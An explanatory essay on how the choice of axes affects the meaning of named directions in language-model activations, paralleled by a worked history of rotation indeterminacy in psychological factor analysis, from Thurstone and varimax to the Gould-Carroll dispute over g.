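# Basis choice and the meaning of directions inside AI models

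## What does it mean to say that a direction in a model stands for something?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does from the numbers it computes. Many of its findings are named directions. For example, researchers report that a language model has a direction for refusal, for truth or for the Golden Gate Bridge. These are directions in an abstract space whose points are the network's internal states. But one can describe the same states along many other directions, and often nothing in the data favours one set over the rest. This raises the question of how much the names depend on the choice of directions. Psychologists have argued over a version of this question, about the factors behind test scores, for most of a century.

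### Activations, directions and axes

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, called the layer's activation for that input. In the fairly small language model that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah studied in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), the list has 1,280 numbers. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, three fix a point in a room, and 1,280 fix a point in a space of 1,280 dimensions. Lengths and angles in that space follow the same formulas as in two or three dimensions.

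Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one activation vector per token from layer to layer. Each layer reads the vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back. The running total is called the residual stream. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write it as the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Because these contributions are summed, we can think of each one as an arrow with its own direction, which later layers may be able to pick out of the sum.

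A direction is a vector without regard to its length. To measure how far an activation h extends along a direction, we take its dot product with a vector v of length one that points that way. The dot product multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the products: h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … . It is zero when the vectors are at right angles and negative when the angle between them is larger. Dividing it by both vectors' lengths gives the cosine of that angle, which interpretability papers very often use to measure similarity.

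The idea that concepts correspond to such directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. On this view, the dot product of an activation with a concept's direction measures how strongly the concept is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction, where an activation far along the direction comes from an input that is centrally about the bridge. The hypothesis does not hold for everything. In some models, the days of the week lie on a circle, which no single direction can capture.

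A basis is a set of axes that gives every activation exactly one list of coordinates. The network's code stores each activation as coordinates in one particular basis, with one axis per position in the list. A rotation replaces those axes with others and preserves all lengths and angles. An invertible linear map can also stretch and shear, as long as the change can be undone. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sort common measurements by which changes leave them the same. Any invertible linear map preserves the number of dimensions that a cloud of points fills. Rotations and uniform scaling preserve angles, but only rotations preserve lengths.

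### How directions get their names

Researchers have five common ways to arrive at a direction with a label:

- A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as deception, from activations. A linear probe learns one weight per coordinate, and the list of weights is the named direction.
- For a difference of means, researchers average the activations over examples that have the property, average them over examples that lack it, and subtract. The result is an arrow from the centre of one group to the centre of the other.
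- Principal components are perpendicular axes in order of how much of the data's variance lies along each. A researcher looks at which inputs fall at the two ends of an axis and supplies a name.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few active items of a large dictionary of directions. The name of an item comes from the inputs that activate it most.
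- A vocabulary readout turns an activation, or a direction, into a score for each token the model knows. The tokens with the highest scores serve as the name.

Researchers using a probe or a difference of means start with a word and look for a direction that matches it. Principal components and sparse autoencoders first produce directions from the data, and a person or, often, another language model then has to find a word for each one.

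### One point, two descriptions

Suppose a model's activations had only two dimensions, and a researcher had named the axes "formal" and "polite". A sentence with coordinates (3, 1) would then count as very formal and slightly polite.

If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, one new axis runs halfway between "formal" and "polite", so moving along it raises both. "Deference" is a fair name for it. The other runs towards "formal" and away from "polite", so we might call it "formal rather than polite". Dot products give the sentence's new coordinates as (3 + 1)/√2 = 2.83 on "deference" and (3 − 1)/√2 = 1.41 on "formal rather than polite". For comparison, consider a second sentence with the old coordinates (1, 3).

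| | formal | polite | deference | formal rather than polite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 3 | 1 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| Second sentence | 1 | 3 | 2.83 | −1.41 |

Both descriptions are complete. We can compute either pair of numbers from the other, and the point lies 3.16 units from the origin in both. But they suggest different theories of what the model has learned, and the two sentences fit both theories perfectly. The left-hand pair suggests that the model tracks formality and politeness separately, while the right-hand pair suggests that it tracks how much deference a situation calls for, and then the style in which to show it.

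### Changing coordinates and singling out directions

Two claims get mixed up in discussions of this kind of example. The first is that changing the coordinates doesn't move the point, and any later step of the computation can be rewritten to give the same result. If a later layer computes a score as one times "formal" plus two times "polite", the point (3, 1) scores 3 + 2 = 5. On the turned axes, the point is (2.83, 1.41) and the weights become 2.12 and −0.71, so the score is 2.12 × 2.83 − 0.71 × 1.41, which is again 5. The same is true if we stretch an axis. Doubling every "formal" coordinate on the original axes turns the point into (6, 1), and halving the corresponding weight keeps the score at 5.

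Real models allow the same manoeuvre. At the end of a language model, the unembedding matrix supplies one vector per token, and the token's score is the dot product of that vector with the final activation. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) spells out the consequence: apply any invertible linear map to the final activations, apply the compensating map to the token vectors, and every next-token probability stays as it was. Elhage and colleagues make the corresponding argument for the whole residual stream, since everything that reads from it or writes to it does so through a matrix that can absorb the change. (Training may still leave some axes special, which would give the network what researchers call a privileged basis.)

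The other claim is that a particular vector stands for something, and this claim can be false. The plane in the example has infinitely many directions, and the point (3, 1) has a dot product with every one of them. Saying that the model has a deference direction means that this direction differs from its neighbours in some way that matters. Barez and colleagues require a feature's activation to be "predictive of, and causally relevant to," the concept. Philosophers have proposed nearly the same criteria. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's, which require a pattern of activations to carry information about a thing and the system to use that information for its task. Much of the literature shows that a pattern carries the information but is vague about the system's use of it.

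Rotating the axes changes a vector's coordinates but not the vector itself. If adding a certain vector makes a model refuse harmless requests, it does so whatever coordinates we use to write it down. The freedom to rotate the axes therefore doesn't make named directions meaningless. Every basis can account for every activation, so the fact that a set of named axes does this doesn't show that it is the right set.

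What a researcher concludes about a model's directions can depend heavily on which concepts they test for. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an example involving a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on the model's activations to tell black stones from white ones, and the probes were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. When they instead trained probes to tell "my" stones from "your" stones, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. A researcher who had tried only the colours might well have concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly.

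A direction that passes a causal test may not be the only structure that affects the behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusal may be one of several structures, across several layers, that affect refusal. It is therefore safer to write "a refusal direction" than "the refusal direction".

### What the data may leave open

Four choices stand between an activation and a sentence about what it means.

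We have to choose axes before we can say what a direction stands for. In the (3, 1) example, describing the points more accurately could not settle which axes to use, and the same holds for large dictionaries of directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) states that accurate reconstruction alone cannot distinguish between rival accounts of what lies behind the same data. Factor analysts, who explain correlated test scores by a few unobserved variables, encountered the same freedom to choose axes long before language models existed.

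How we measure angles is also a choice. "Deference" and "formal rather than polite" are at right angles before the harmless stretch that doubled every "formal" coordinate, and at 53 degrees after it. So a finding that two concepts are perpendicular, which researchers like to interpret as independence, depends on a scale that the model's outputs do not determine. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, see little reason to expect ordinary Euclidean geometry to be the right one for activations. Yao and colleagues note that subtracting two means does not require a measure of length and angle, but finding principal components does, because variance along an axis is undefined until length is defined.

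A readout is a fixed map that turns an activation into something a person can name. A probe's weights are a readout, and they generally don't point in the direction in which the concept moves the activation. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with the features "cat" and "happy". As a numerical example, suppose "cat" adds the vector (1, 0) to an activation and "happy" adds (1, 1). A probe for "cat" should ignore "happy", so its weights must be perpendicular to (1, 1). The weights (1, −1) meet this condition, giving 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". The best direction for reading "cat" is therefore 45 degrees away from the direction in which "cat" moves the activation. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the reading direction a filter and the moving direction a pattern, and identifies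 the filter with the linear probe and the pattern with the difference of means.

In practice, the gap may be small or large. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the two kinds of direction in two open-weight models, a Llama and a Qwen. For compassion, the two directions were nearly identical, with an average cosine of 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, the average was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen. A cosine of 0.80 means that two directions both labelled "honesty" are about 37 degrees apart.

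The last choice is the projection. People can't visualize 1,280 dimensions, so researchers keep one, two or three and drop the rest. In the table above, the two sentences look identical if we keep only the deference axis, but opposite if we keep only the "formal rather than polite" axis.

### What would make a choice non-arbitrary

A statistical property of the data can single out particular axes. Suppose that most sentences in the example were either formal or polite but rarely both, so that the points looked like (3, 0) and (0, 2). Half of these coordinates are zero. On the turned axes, the same points become (2.12, 2.12) and (1.41, −1.41), neither of which contains a zero. A rule that selects the axes with the most zeros would therefore select "formal" and "polite", but using that rule is an assumption that needs justification.

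The architecture could also single out particular directions. Some steps inside a transformer layer act on each coordinate separately, for example by setting every negative number to zero, so applying them along rotated axes would give a different result than applying them along the network's own.

Causal effects offer a more direct test. If adding a vector changes the model's behaviour in the way we would predict from its name, and neighbouring vectors do so less well, that is evidence for the name whichever basis we use to describe the model. Agreement across models would also be evidence. If the same directions stand out in separately trained networks, after allowing for their different coordinates, they are unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

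These grounds can support giving the same word to different vectors. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, derived directions for three behaviours in one Llama model and tested each direction both as a detector and as a vector to add. For deception and for awareness of high stakes, a probe detected best on unfamiliar data, but adding the difference of means had more effect on the model's own judgement of whether the behaviour was present. For sycophancy, agreeing with a user against the facts, the pattern reversed, perhaps in part because of how the training examples were built.

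## Why do correlations not determine which factors lie behind them?

People who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on another. Factor analysts explain such correlations by assuming that several tests depend on a few unobserved variables, called factors. In *Multiple Factor Analysis* (1931), the psychologist Louis Thurstone applied the method to a table of correlations between the interests of eighteen professions. Four factors accounted for the table, and he named them interest in science, in language, in people and in business. Engineering had a high loading on science and a rather low one on language, while law had the reverse. These names describe axes, as "formal" and "polite" did in the earlier example, and the correlations alone do not determine where the axes go.

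### The factor model

Let x be the list of one person's scores on p tests, which we standardize so that each test has mean 0 and variance 1. The model is

x = Λf + e

Here f is the list of the person's scores on m factors, where m is smaller than p. Λ is a table of loadings with one row per test and one column per factor. The last term, e, contains a unique part for each test, which covers measurement error and anything that only that test measures. The model assumes that the unique parts are uncorrelated with the factors and with each other, so any correlation between two tests must come from the factors. For now, we also assume that the factors are uncorrelated with each other and have variance 1.

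Under these assumptions, we get the correlation between two tests by multiplying their loadings factor by factor and adding the products. In matrix form, the whole correlation table is

Σ = ΛΛ' + Ψ

where Λ' is Λ with its rows and columns swapped, and Ψ holds the variances of the unique parts, which affect only the diagonal.

Suppose two verbal tests each load 0.6 on a first factor and 0.4 on a second, and two spatial tests each load 0.6 on the first and −0.4 on the second. All four tests depend equally on the first factor, so we might call it "general ability". The second raises verbal scores and lowers spatial ones, so we can call it a contrast. The two verbal tests correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and so do the two spatial tests. A verbal and a spatial test correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.20.

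### Turning the factors

Let T be any rotation of the factor axes. Rotating and then rotating back does nothing, so TT' is the identity matrix and we can insert it into the model for free:

x = Λf + e = Λ(TT')f + e = (ΛT)(T'f) + e

Applying a rotation T gives another factor model, with loadings ΛT and factors T'f. The new factors are still uncorrelated with variance 1, and the unique parts are unchanged. The correlations are also the same, because (ΛT)(ΛT)' = ΛTT'Λ' = ΛΛ'.

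In the example, suppose we turn the axes by 45 degrees and choose the sign of the second so that the spatial tests load positively on it. A verbal test then has loadings of (0.6 + 0.4)/√2 = 0.71 on the first axis and (0.6 − 0.4)/√2 = 0.14 on the second. A spatial test has loadings of 0.14 on the first and 0.71 on the second.

| | general | contrast | verbal | spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
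| Reading | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Paper folding | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Map reading | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

Now there seems to be a verbal ability and a spatial ability, each of which helps a little with the other kind of test. The correlation within a pair is 0.71² + 0.14² = 0.52, and between the pairs it is 2 × 0.71 × 0.14 = 0.20, as before. A statistic that measures how well the model reproduces the correlations must therefore come out the same for both solutions. Testing more people doesn't help either, since the two solutions agree even on the exact correlations in the whole population. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the correlations contain everything there is to know about how the tests are related. (Other distributions can carry extra information that fixes the axes.)

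The choice of 45 degrees is arbitrary. If we turn the axes by 34 degrees instead, the verbal tests load 0.72 on the first factor and zero on the second, while the spatial tests load 0.28 on the first and 0.67 on the second. These loadings suggest a verbal ability that all four tests need, plus a second factor that only the spatial tests need. The number of free angles grows with the number of factors, from one angle with two factors to ten with five.

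Thurstone represented each test as an arrow whose coordinates are its loadings. The correlations depend only on the lengths of the arrows and the angles between them, and these don't change when we rotate the axes. He wrote that the location of the axes is "arbitrary and not at all given by the intercorrelations". His rule in 1931 was to run the first axis through the centre of gravity of a group of positively correlated tests. Applying this rule to all four tests here produces the general factor.

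With only four tests, the correlations also don't determine how much of each test's variance is shared. Steiger (1994), in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's*, points out that four tests never determine the unique variances of a two-factor model. In the example, the factors account for 0.52 of the variance of each verbal test, but 0.60 for one and 0.45 for the other would reproduce all the correlations equally well. With enough tests for the number of factors, this problem almost always goes away, but the rotation problem remains.

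### Simple structure

Thurstone's eventual answer was to prefer the axes that make the loadings simple. The thought is that a given test should draw on only some of the abilities people have, so the right axes should produce many zeros. Browne (2001), in *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, lists the five rules that Thurstone gave in 1947 for a table with m factors:

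1. Each test should have a zero loading on at least one factor.
2. Each factor should have at least m zero loadings.
3. For every pair of factors, several tests should load on one and not on the other.
4. With four or more factors, several tests should load on neither member of any given pair.
5. Few tests should load on both members of a pair.

For years, researchers turned the axes by hand to satisfy these rules, which could take weeks or months and left plenty of room for what they already believed about the tests. Computers needed a single number to optimize. The most popular choice has been varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958. It looks for the rotation that maximizes

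V = Σⱼ [ (1/p) Σᵢ λᵢⱼ⁴ − ( (1/p) Σᵢ λᵢⱼ² )² ]

where λᵢⱼ is the loading of test i on factor j. The expression in square brackets is the variance of the squared loadings in one column. It is large when a factor has some big loadings and some tiny ones, and zero when all its loadings are the same size. (The usual version first rescales the tests so that every row counts equally. In the example, all the rows already do.)

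In the general-and-contrast solution, every squared loading is 0.36 in the first column and 0.16 in the second, so V = 0. In the verbal-and-spatial solution, each column contains 0.50 twice and 0.02 twice. Every entry differs from the mean of 0.26 by 0.24, so each column has a variance of 0.24² = 0.0576, and V = 0.115 for the two columns together. Rotating the general-and-contrast axes by an angle θ gives V = 0.115 × sin²(2θ), which peaks at 45 degrees. Varimax therefore selects the verbal and spatial factors, and the solution with a general factor has the lowest possible V.

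But we built that preference into the formula. An older criterion, quartimax, maximizes the sum of the fourth powers of all the loadings, and Browne notes that it is more likely than varimax to produce a general factor. The two criteria agree on the example. But if the loadings were 0.8 and ±0.3, the correlations would be 0.73 within the pairs and 0.55 between them. Quartimax would then score the general-and-contrast solution at 1.67 and the verbal-and-spatial one at 1.53, so it would keep the general factor. Varimax would still give the general factor a score of zero and turn the axes by 45 degrees. Both criteria are reasonable ways to define "simple" precisely, but they lead to different accounts of what the tests measure.

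Varimax can also miss factors we know are there. Thurstone made up measurements for thirty boxes, computed 26 further variables from three basic characteristics of each box, and analysed the correlations. He could recover the three characteristics by rotating by hand, helped by knowing what they were. Browne reports that varimax and other standard methods fail on these data. Varimax fails because it works best when each variable depends on only one characteristic, and most of the 26 depend on more than one. Thurstone's first rule was less demanding, since it requires only one zero per test.

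Steiger writes that the easy availability of rotation programs may have made people forget to ask why many systems of variables should have a simple structure at all. Even if every test drew on every ability, a program would still find the axes with the most near-zero loadings.

### Letting the factors correlate

So far we have assumed that the factors are uncorrelated, which is strange for abilities. Oblique rotation drops this assumption. If Φ is the table of correlations between the factors, the model implies Σ = ΛΦΛ' + Ψ. T can then be any invertible linear map, not just a rotation, as long as we adjust Φ to compensate and keep the factors' variances at 1.

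This extra freedom lets us remove the loadings of 0.14 in the example. The verbal tests can load 0.72 on a verbal factor and zero on a spatial one, and the spatial tests the other way round. The correlation within each pair is then 0.72² = 0.52, and the correlation between the pairs is 0.20 if the factors correlate at 0.20/0.52 = 0.38. Every test now loads on exactly one factor, which meets the definition of perfect simple structure in *Algebraic Approach for Orthomax Rotations* (2025).

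The overlap between verbal and spatial tests is still there, but it now appears in the correlation between the factors instead of in the small loadings. That correlation needs its own explanation, and an obvious candidate is a general factor behind both abilities.

*An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (Bottazzi Schenone, Iannaccio and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven solutions, one unrotated and ten rotated, on each of five datasets. Within each dataset, the factors explained the same share of variance in all eleven solutions. That share was 46 per cent for a dataset of 24 psychological tests taken by 301 people. The solutions differed in simplicity, which the paper measured with an index that runs from 0, when a factor loads equally on every test, to 1, when it loads on a single test. On the psychological tests, the unrotated solution scored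 0.23, the five orthogonal rotations about 0.42, and the five oblique rotations between 0.51 and 0.52. Oblique rotations were usually the simplest on the other datasets too, though one of them, geomin, scored lower than the orthogonal rotation varimax on measurements of wine.

The oblique solutions were almost equally simple, but they gave different estimates of how closely the abilities are related. On the psychological tests, the typical correlation between factors (a root mean square) was 0.31 with oblimin and 0.48 with promax. Both solutions fit the data equally well, so fit can't show whether mental abilities are strongly or weakly related.

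Bottazzi Schenone and colleagues recommend combining their index with checks based on Thurstone's rules. They say that when both support a solution, its structure reflects real properties of the data. That seems right if it means that the tests fall into clear clusters, as the four tests in the example do. But clear clusters don't show that each cluster has its own cause, because the solution with a general factor describes the same clusters.

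### Why principal components are unique

Principal components, the perpendicular axes ordered by variance, don't seem to have this problem. Each is a weighted sum of the tests, with squared weights that add up to 1. If their variances all differ, the components are unique except for their signs.

For the four tests, the first component weights every test by 0.5 and has variance 1.92, which is 48 per cent of the total of 4. The second weights the verbal tests by 0.5 and the spatial tests by −0.5, and has variance 1.12. The last two both have variance 0.48, so we can rotate them freely within their plane.

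The first two components look just like "general ability" and the contrast, but this doesn't settle the matter in favour of the general factor. The components depend only on the correlations, and a verbal and a spatial ability would have produced exactly the same correlations, so the components would still have been an overall score and a difference. They are unique because we asked for the direction of greatest variance, and causes need not lie along such directions.

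They also depend on which tests someone happened to include. If we add a third verbal test with the same correlations as the other two, the weights in the first component become 0.49 for each verbal test and 0.36 for each spatial one. This makes "general ability" more verbal, although nothing about the people has changed.

### Scores on a factor

Components also differ from factors in that we can calculate anyone's score on a component exactly, because it is a weighted sum of the tests. The same is true of the dot product of an activation with a chosen direction. A factor in the model x = Λf + e is not a sum of the tests. Each person in the example has six unknowns, two factor scores and four unique parts, but only four test results to infer them from. So even if we fix the loadings, the test results don't determine the factor scores.

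The best we can do from the tests is a weighted sum that correlates with the factor as highly as possible. That highest correlation is the multiple correlation R. The weighted sum, f̂, has variance R², but the model says that the factor has variance 1. To make up the difference, we can take any variable s that has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with all the tests, even one from a random number generator, and define

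f₁ = f̂ + √(1 − R²) s
f₂ = f̂ − √(1 − R²) s

Both sets of scores have variance 1 and the right correlations with the tests. If we adjust the unique parts to match, both satisfy every assumption of the model. They share the part with variance R² and have opposite signs on the rest, so their correlation is R² − (1 − R²) = 2R² − 1. This is the lowest possible correlation between two valid sets of scores.

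In the example, R² = 0.75 for the general factor, so two valid sets of scores on "general ability" can have a correlation as low as 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. Someone who scores one standard deviation above the mean on all four tests has a best estimate of 1.25 on the general factor. If their value of s is 1, they score 1.75 in the first set and 0.75 in the second. Another person with identical test results but s = −1 scores 0.75 in the first set and 1.75 in the second.

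Our choice of axes affects how much two valid sets of scores for the same factor can differ. For the verbal and spatial factors, R² is 0.66, so two such sets can correlate as low as 0.32. For the contrast factor, R² is 0.57 and the correlation can be as low as 0.14. At R² = 0.5, the two sets can be completely uncorrelated. *Factor Indeterminacy in Generalizability Theory* (Ward, 1986) shows that this happens with two tests of a single factor if the tests correlate at one third.

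Such values of R² are not unusually low for the field. *How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?* (2023) suggests that estimated scores should share at least 50 per cent of their variance with the factor, and that 80 or 90 per cent would be more reasonable. At 50 per cent, choosing people by the best estimates was right about two thirds of the time in a simulation in *On the construction of all factors of the model for factor analysis* (2002).

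The problem affects more than individual scores, because s could be a meaningful variable. Suppose shoe size is uncorrelated with all four tests. If we use it as s, the resulting scores on the general factor correlate at 0.5 with shoe size, while the mirror-image set correlates at −0.5. The loadings are the same in both cases, and psychologists name factors by looking at the loadings. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, concludes that we cannot strictly infer what a factor means from the model's parameters. The worry goes back to Edwin Wilson's review of Charles Spearman's 1927 book on general intelligence, where Wilson observed that more than one constructed variable could serve as Spearman's general factor.

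Some statisticians think this exaggerates the importance of ordinary uncertainty. In the 1980s, David Bartholomew argued that a factor score is a random quantity, that the tests give us a probability distribution for it, and that reporting the width of that distribution is enough. Peeters agrees that we should report the width but doesn't think this solves the problem. The most probable scores have too little variance to be the model's factor (0.75 instead of 1 in the example), and infinitely many other sets of scores have the right variance.

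Adding tests reduces the indeterminacy. With twelve tests like the four above, half of them verbal, R² for the general factor rises to 0.90 and the lowest possible correlation to 0.80. With forty tests, the figures are 0.97 and 0.94. Peeters proves that the indeterminacy vanishes as the number of tests goes to infinity, provided that each factor keeps its share of the tests and their loadings don't shrink toward zero. He therefore thinks the model is better suited to data with very many variables than to a typical psychological survey. Steiger had already objected that such arguments assume future tests would depend on the same factors as the existing ones. He considered this circular, because the question is which factors the existing tests depend on.

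## Did psychologists show that rotated factors are real?

Rotating the axes never changes how well a set of factors fits the data, so anyone who believes in a particular factor needs an argument other than fit. The pioneers of factor analysis knew this but disagreed about what a factor is. Later psychologists tried to settle whether factors are real by using objects of known dimensions, and then evidence from drugs and heredity.

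### Energy, bonds, classes and clusters

Scores on different mental tests almost always correlate positively. In 1904, Charles Spearman explained this with a single general factor, g, plus one specific factor for each test. He later suggested that g was something like mental energy, which a person can apply to any intellectual task.

If tests share only one common factor, their correlations must follow a pattern. *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis* (Johnson, 2014) uses the example of four tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings, so the first two correlate at 0.48 and the last two at 0.20. Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and the product of the two pairs' correlations is the same each time: 0.48 × 0.20 = 0.40 × 0.24 = 0.32 × 0.30 = 0.096. Spearman looked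 for this equality in real data and took it as a sign of g.

In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern can arise without a general factor. Suppose the mind contains a huge number of small, independent causes ("bonds"), and each test draws on a random selection of them. If one test uses a fraction p of the bonds and another uses a fraction q, they share a fraction pq on average, so their correlation is pq/√(pq) = √(pq). If the four tests use 64, 36, 25 and 16 per cent of the bonds, the first two correlate at √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48, and the other five correlations also match those in Johnson's example. We therefore can't use Spearman's equality to tell one large cause from thousands of small ones. This ambiguity is more serious than that of rotation, which doesn't change the number of factors.

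Cyril Burt, who succeeded Spearman at University College London, described factors as principles of classification. On this view, a factor is a way of sorting people and tests, so we can ask whether it is useful but not whether it exists, as with a line of longitude.

Thurstone's position is the hardest to interpret, because he admitted that the axes were arbitrary but still hoped to find the right ones. In his 1933 address to the American Psychological Association, published as *The Vectors of Mind* (Thurstone, 1934), he compared factors to forces in physics. We can describe a particle's acceleration by one force or by three forces along the x, y and z axes, and he thought it made no sense to ask how many there "really" are. The same ambiguity arose in one of his own studies, in which 1,300 people each described someone they knew by underlining adjectives on a list. Five factors accounted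 for the correlations between sixty adjectives, but the correlations didn't determine what those factors were.

He then applied this to g. A psychologist can put together several batteries of tests, each with a single common factor. But if a few tests from each battery are combined, one factor is no longer enough, and it is then unclear which of the original factors was g. Spearman used perceptual tests as the reference. Thurstone replied that this choice was "statistically arbitrary", since we could just as well start from verbal or arithmetical ability. William Brown had used a set of twenty tests to support Spearman, and when Thurstone reanalysed them, they fell into a verbal group and a perceptual group. Brown had identified the perceptual group with g and attributed the rest to verbal ability. Thurstone thought it would be equally logical to call the verbal group general and treat perception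 as the special ability.

The groups don't depend on the axes. In the earlier example with four tests, the arrows for the verbal and spatial tests are 67 degrees apart however we turn the axes. In 1933, Thurstone therefore wanted to define abilities by clusters of tests, though he said these categories should be temporary. He recognized that the clusters were correlated and that something more fundamental must underlie them. He hoped research on heredity would eventually find a set of perpendicular axes that matched independent genetic elements. An axis through the middle of all the tests would be handy for rough descriptions, but he called it "fictitious".

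In his later books, Thurstone relied on simple structure and argued that it could reveal functional unities, distinct processes that operate as units in the mind. The argument has some merit. With m factors and oblique axes, we can generally turn each axis so that m − 1 tests have zero loadings on it, whatever the data. With two factors, for example, we can always get one zero per factor. If nine other tests also have zero loadings, we didn't force them to, so we have learned something about the tests. As Browne explains, most of Thurstone's five rules ask for more zeros than are needed to fix the axes, which makes the solution more stable. Still, the extra zeros show only that the tests are arranged in a special way. Thomson could explain this by saying that verbal tests draw on one pool of bonds and spatial tests on another.

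### Can we rotate g out of existence?

The best-known attack on g came from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, in his 1981 book *The Mismeasure of Man* and again in a 1994 review of *The Bell Curve*. Carroll (1995), in *The Mismeasure of Man (commentary by J.B. Carroll)*, quotes the argument at length before replying to it. Step by step, it goes roughly like this:

1. Many positions of the axes fit the same correlations equally well, and moving from one to another loses no information.
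2. If the first axis runs through the middle of all the tests, there is a general factor. If the axes run through the clusters instead, the general factor disappears or becomes much weaker.
3. The mathematics doesn't favour either position.
4. A real property of the head wouldn't come and go with our choice between equally good descriptions.
5. So g isn't a real property of the head.

The mathematical steps are correct, but the argument relies on the false assumption that a real property must appear in every good description. We can describe a box by its height and width, or equally well by its height plus its width ("size") and its height minus its width ("slimness"). The box still has a height, even though the second description doesn't list it. The same argument would also show that the verbal and spatial abilities that replace g after rotation aren't real, because we can rotate those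 away too.

If the solutions with and without g fit equally well, the good fit of the solution with g is not evidence for g, so a case for g needs other evidence.

Carroll, a psychologist who had spent decades analysing tests of ability, replied that simple structure adds information because it shows more clearly how much each test measures each factor. When the axes through the clusters are correlated, a second-order factor can explain the correlations. Thurstone himself came to accept a second-order general factor, g. The British psychiatrist Max Hamilton had remarked in 1958 that the general factor had returned after being rejected.

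In the example with four tests and oblique axes, each test loaded 0.72 on its own factor, and the verbal and spatial factors correlated at 0.38. Suppose a second-order g affects both factors equally. We can't check this assumption from the data, because there is only one correlation to explain. Each factor then loads √0.38 = 0.62 on g, so each test loads 0.72 × 0.62 = 0.45 on g. Squaring that gives 0.20, which is the correlation between a verbal and a spatial test.

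Gould's answer was that second-order g was only a fancier way of acknowledging that the correlations between mental tests are nearly all positive. Carroll objected that geometry doesn't guarantee positive correlations between the axes, and he is right that these are an empirical discovery. But Gould's point also holds in the example. The g that returns contains only the 0.20 we started with, and Thomson's bonds would explain the 0.20 just as well.

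Gould and Carroll also disagreed about how big second-order g is. Gould wrote that it rarely accounts for more than a small percentage of the total information in a set of tests, which Carroll called an "egregious error". Carroll estimated that a factor such as g typically makes up about half of the common-factor variance in a cognitive test. Gould's figure is a share of the total, whereas Carroll's is a share of only the variance that the factors explain. In the example, second-order g accounts for 20 per cent of each test's total variance, but 38 per cent of the explained variance. The size of g also depends on the method used to extract it. The unrotated general factor, like second-order g, loads equally on all four tests, but its loadings are 0.6, so it accounts for 36 per cent of the total variance and 69 per cent of the explained variance.

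Even when g disappears in this way, the loadings still contain it. Ertel (2013), in *Factor Analysis*, quotes Arthur Jensen as explaining that rotation spreads g across the small loadings. In the earlier example, the verbal tests still loaded 0.14 on the spatial factor after varimax rotation, and the spatial tests loaded 0.14 on the verbal factor. The whole correlation between the two kinds of test depends on these small loadings, which researchers tend to ignore when they name the factors.

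Carroll denied that factor analysts regard factors as things. He called them sources of variance, or "latent traits" that help explain what we observe, and said that whether a factor causes anything is a question for later research. He also conceded that g depends partly on which tests go into the battery, so that a very verbal battery gives a verbal g. Psychologists, he acknowledged, still disagreed about whether g is one trait or a composite of several. This position is reasonable but much weaker than the claim that g is a real property in the head. Gould wrote that nothing in *The Bell Curve* had angered him more than its failure to justify that claim.

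### Do the correlations require a common cause?

Johnson, a philosopher of science, argues more carefully for taking factors seriously. He starts from Hans Reichenbach's principle that when two things are correlated, some shared causal structure must be responsible. Factor analysis builds this principle into its equations by requiring that no correlation between the tests remain once the factors are held fixed.

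Under that requirement, as we saw, the tests don't determine anyone's factor score, and the best estimate from them has too little variance to be the factor. Johnson shows that no linear model can have both a common cause and scores that the data determine. The estimate makes the observed scores more probable than the factor does, so a researcher who prefers the factor gives up some predictive accuracy for an explanation.

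Johnson concludes that Gould was wrong to call factor analysis a "brutally empirical technique", because it is an inference to the best explanation and no more suspicious than many others in science. But even if we accept Reichenbach's principle, it implies only that there are common causes. Thomson's bonds also meet this requirement, since two tests that share a thousand bonds have a thousand common causes.

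New data may not settle what a factor is, either. Suppose four tests of mental rotation share a factor, and we add a fifth test in which people work out where they are from a description of a walk. The five tests give us a slightly different factor. We could say we have learned more about the ability to rotate objects, or that we are now studying a broader ability for spatial reasoning. Johnson thinks there may be no fact about which is right. Carroll's remark that g depends on the battery of tests raises the same question about general intelligence.

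### Boxes of known size

The best evidence that rotation can find real causes comes from boxes, whose dimensions anyone can measure. Thurstone took 20 boxes and calculated 20 variables from the length, width and height of each, such as the squared length or the sum of the squared length and the squared width. Three factors accounted for the correlations among these variables, and each factor matched one of the three dimensions only after he rotated them to simple structure.

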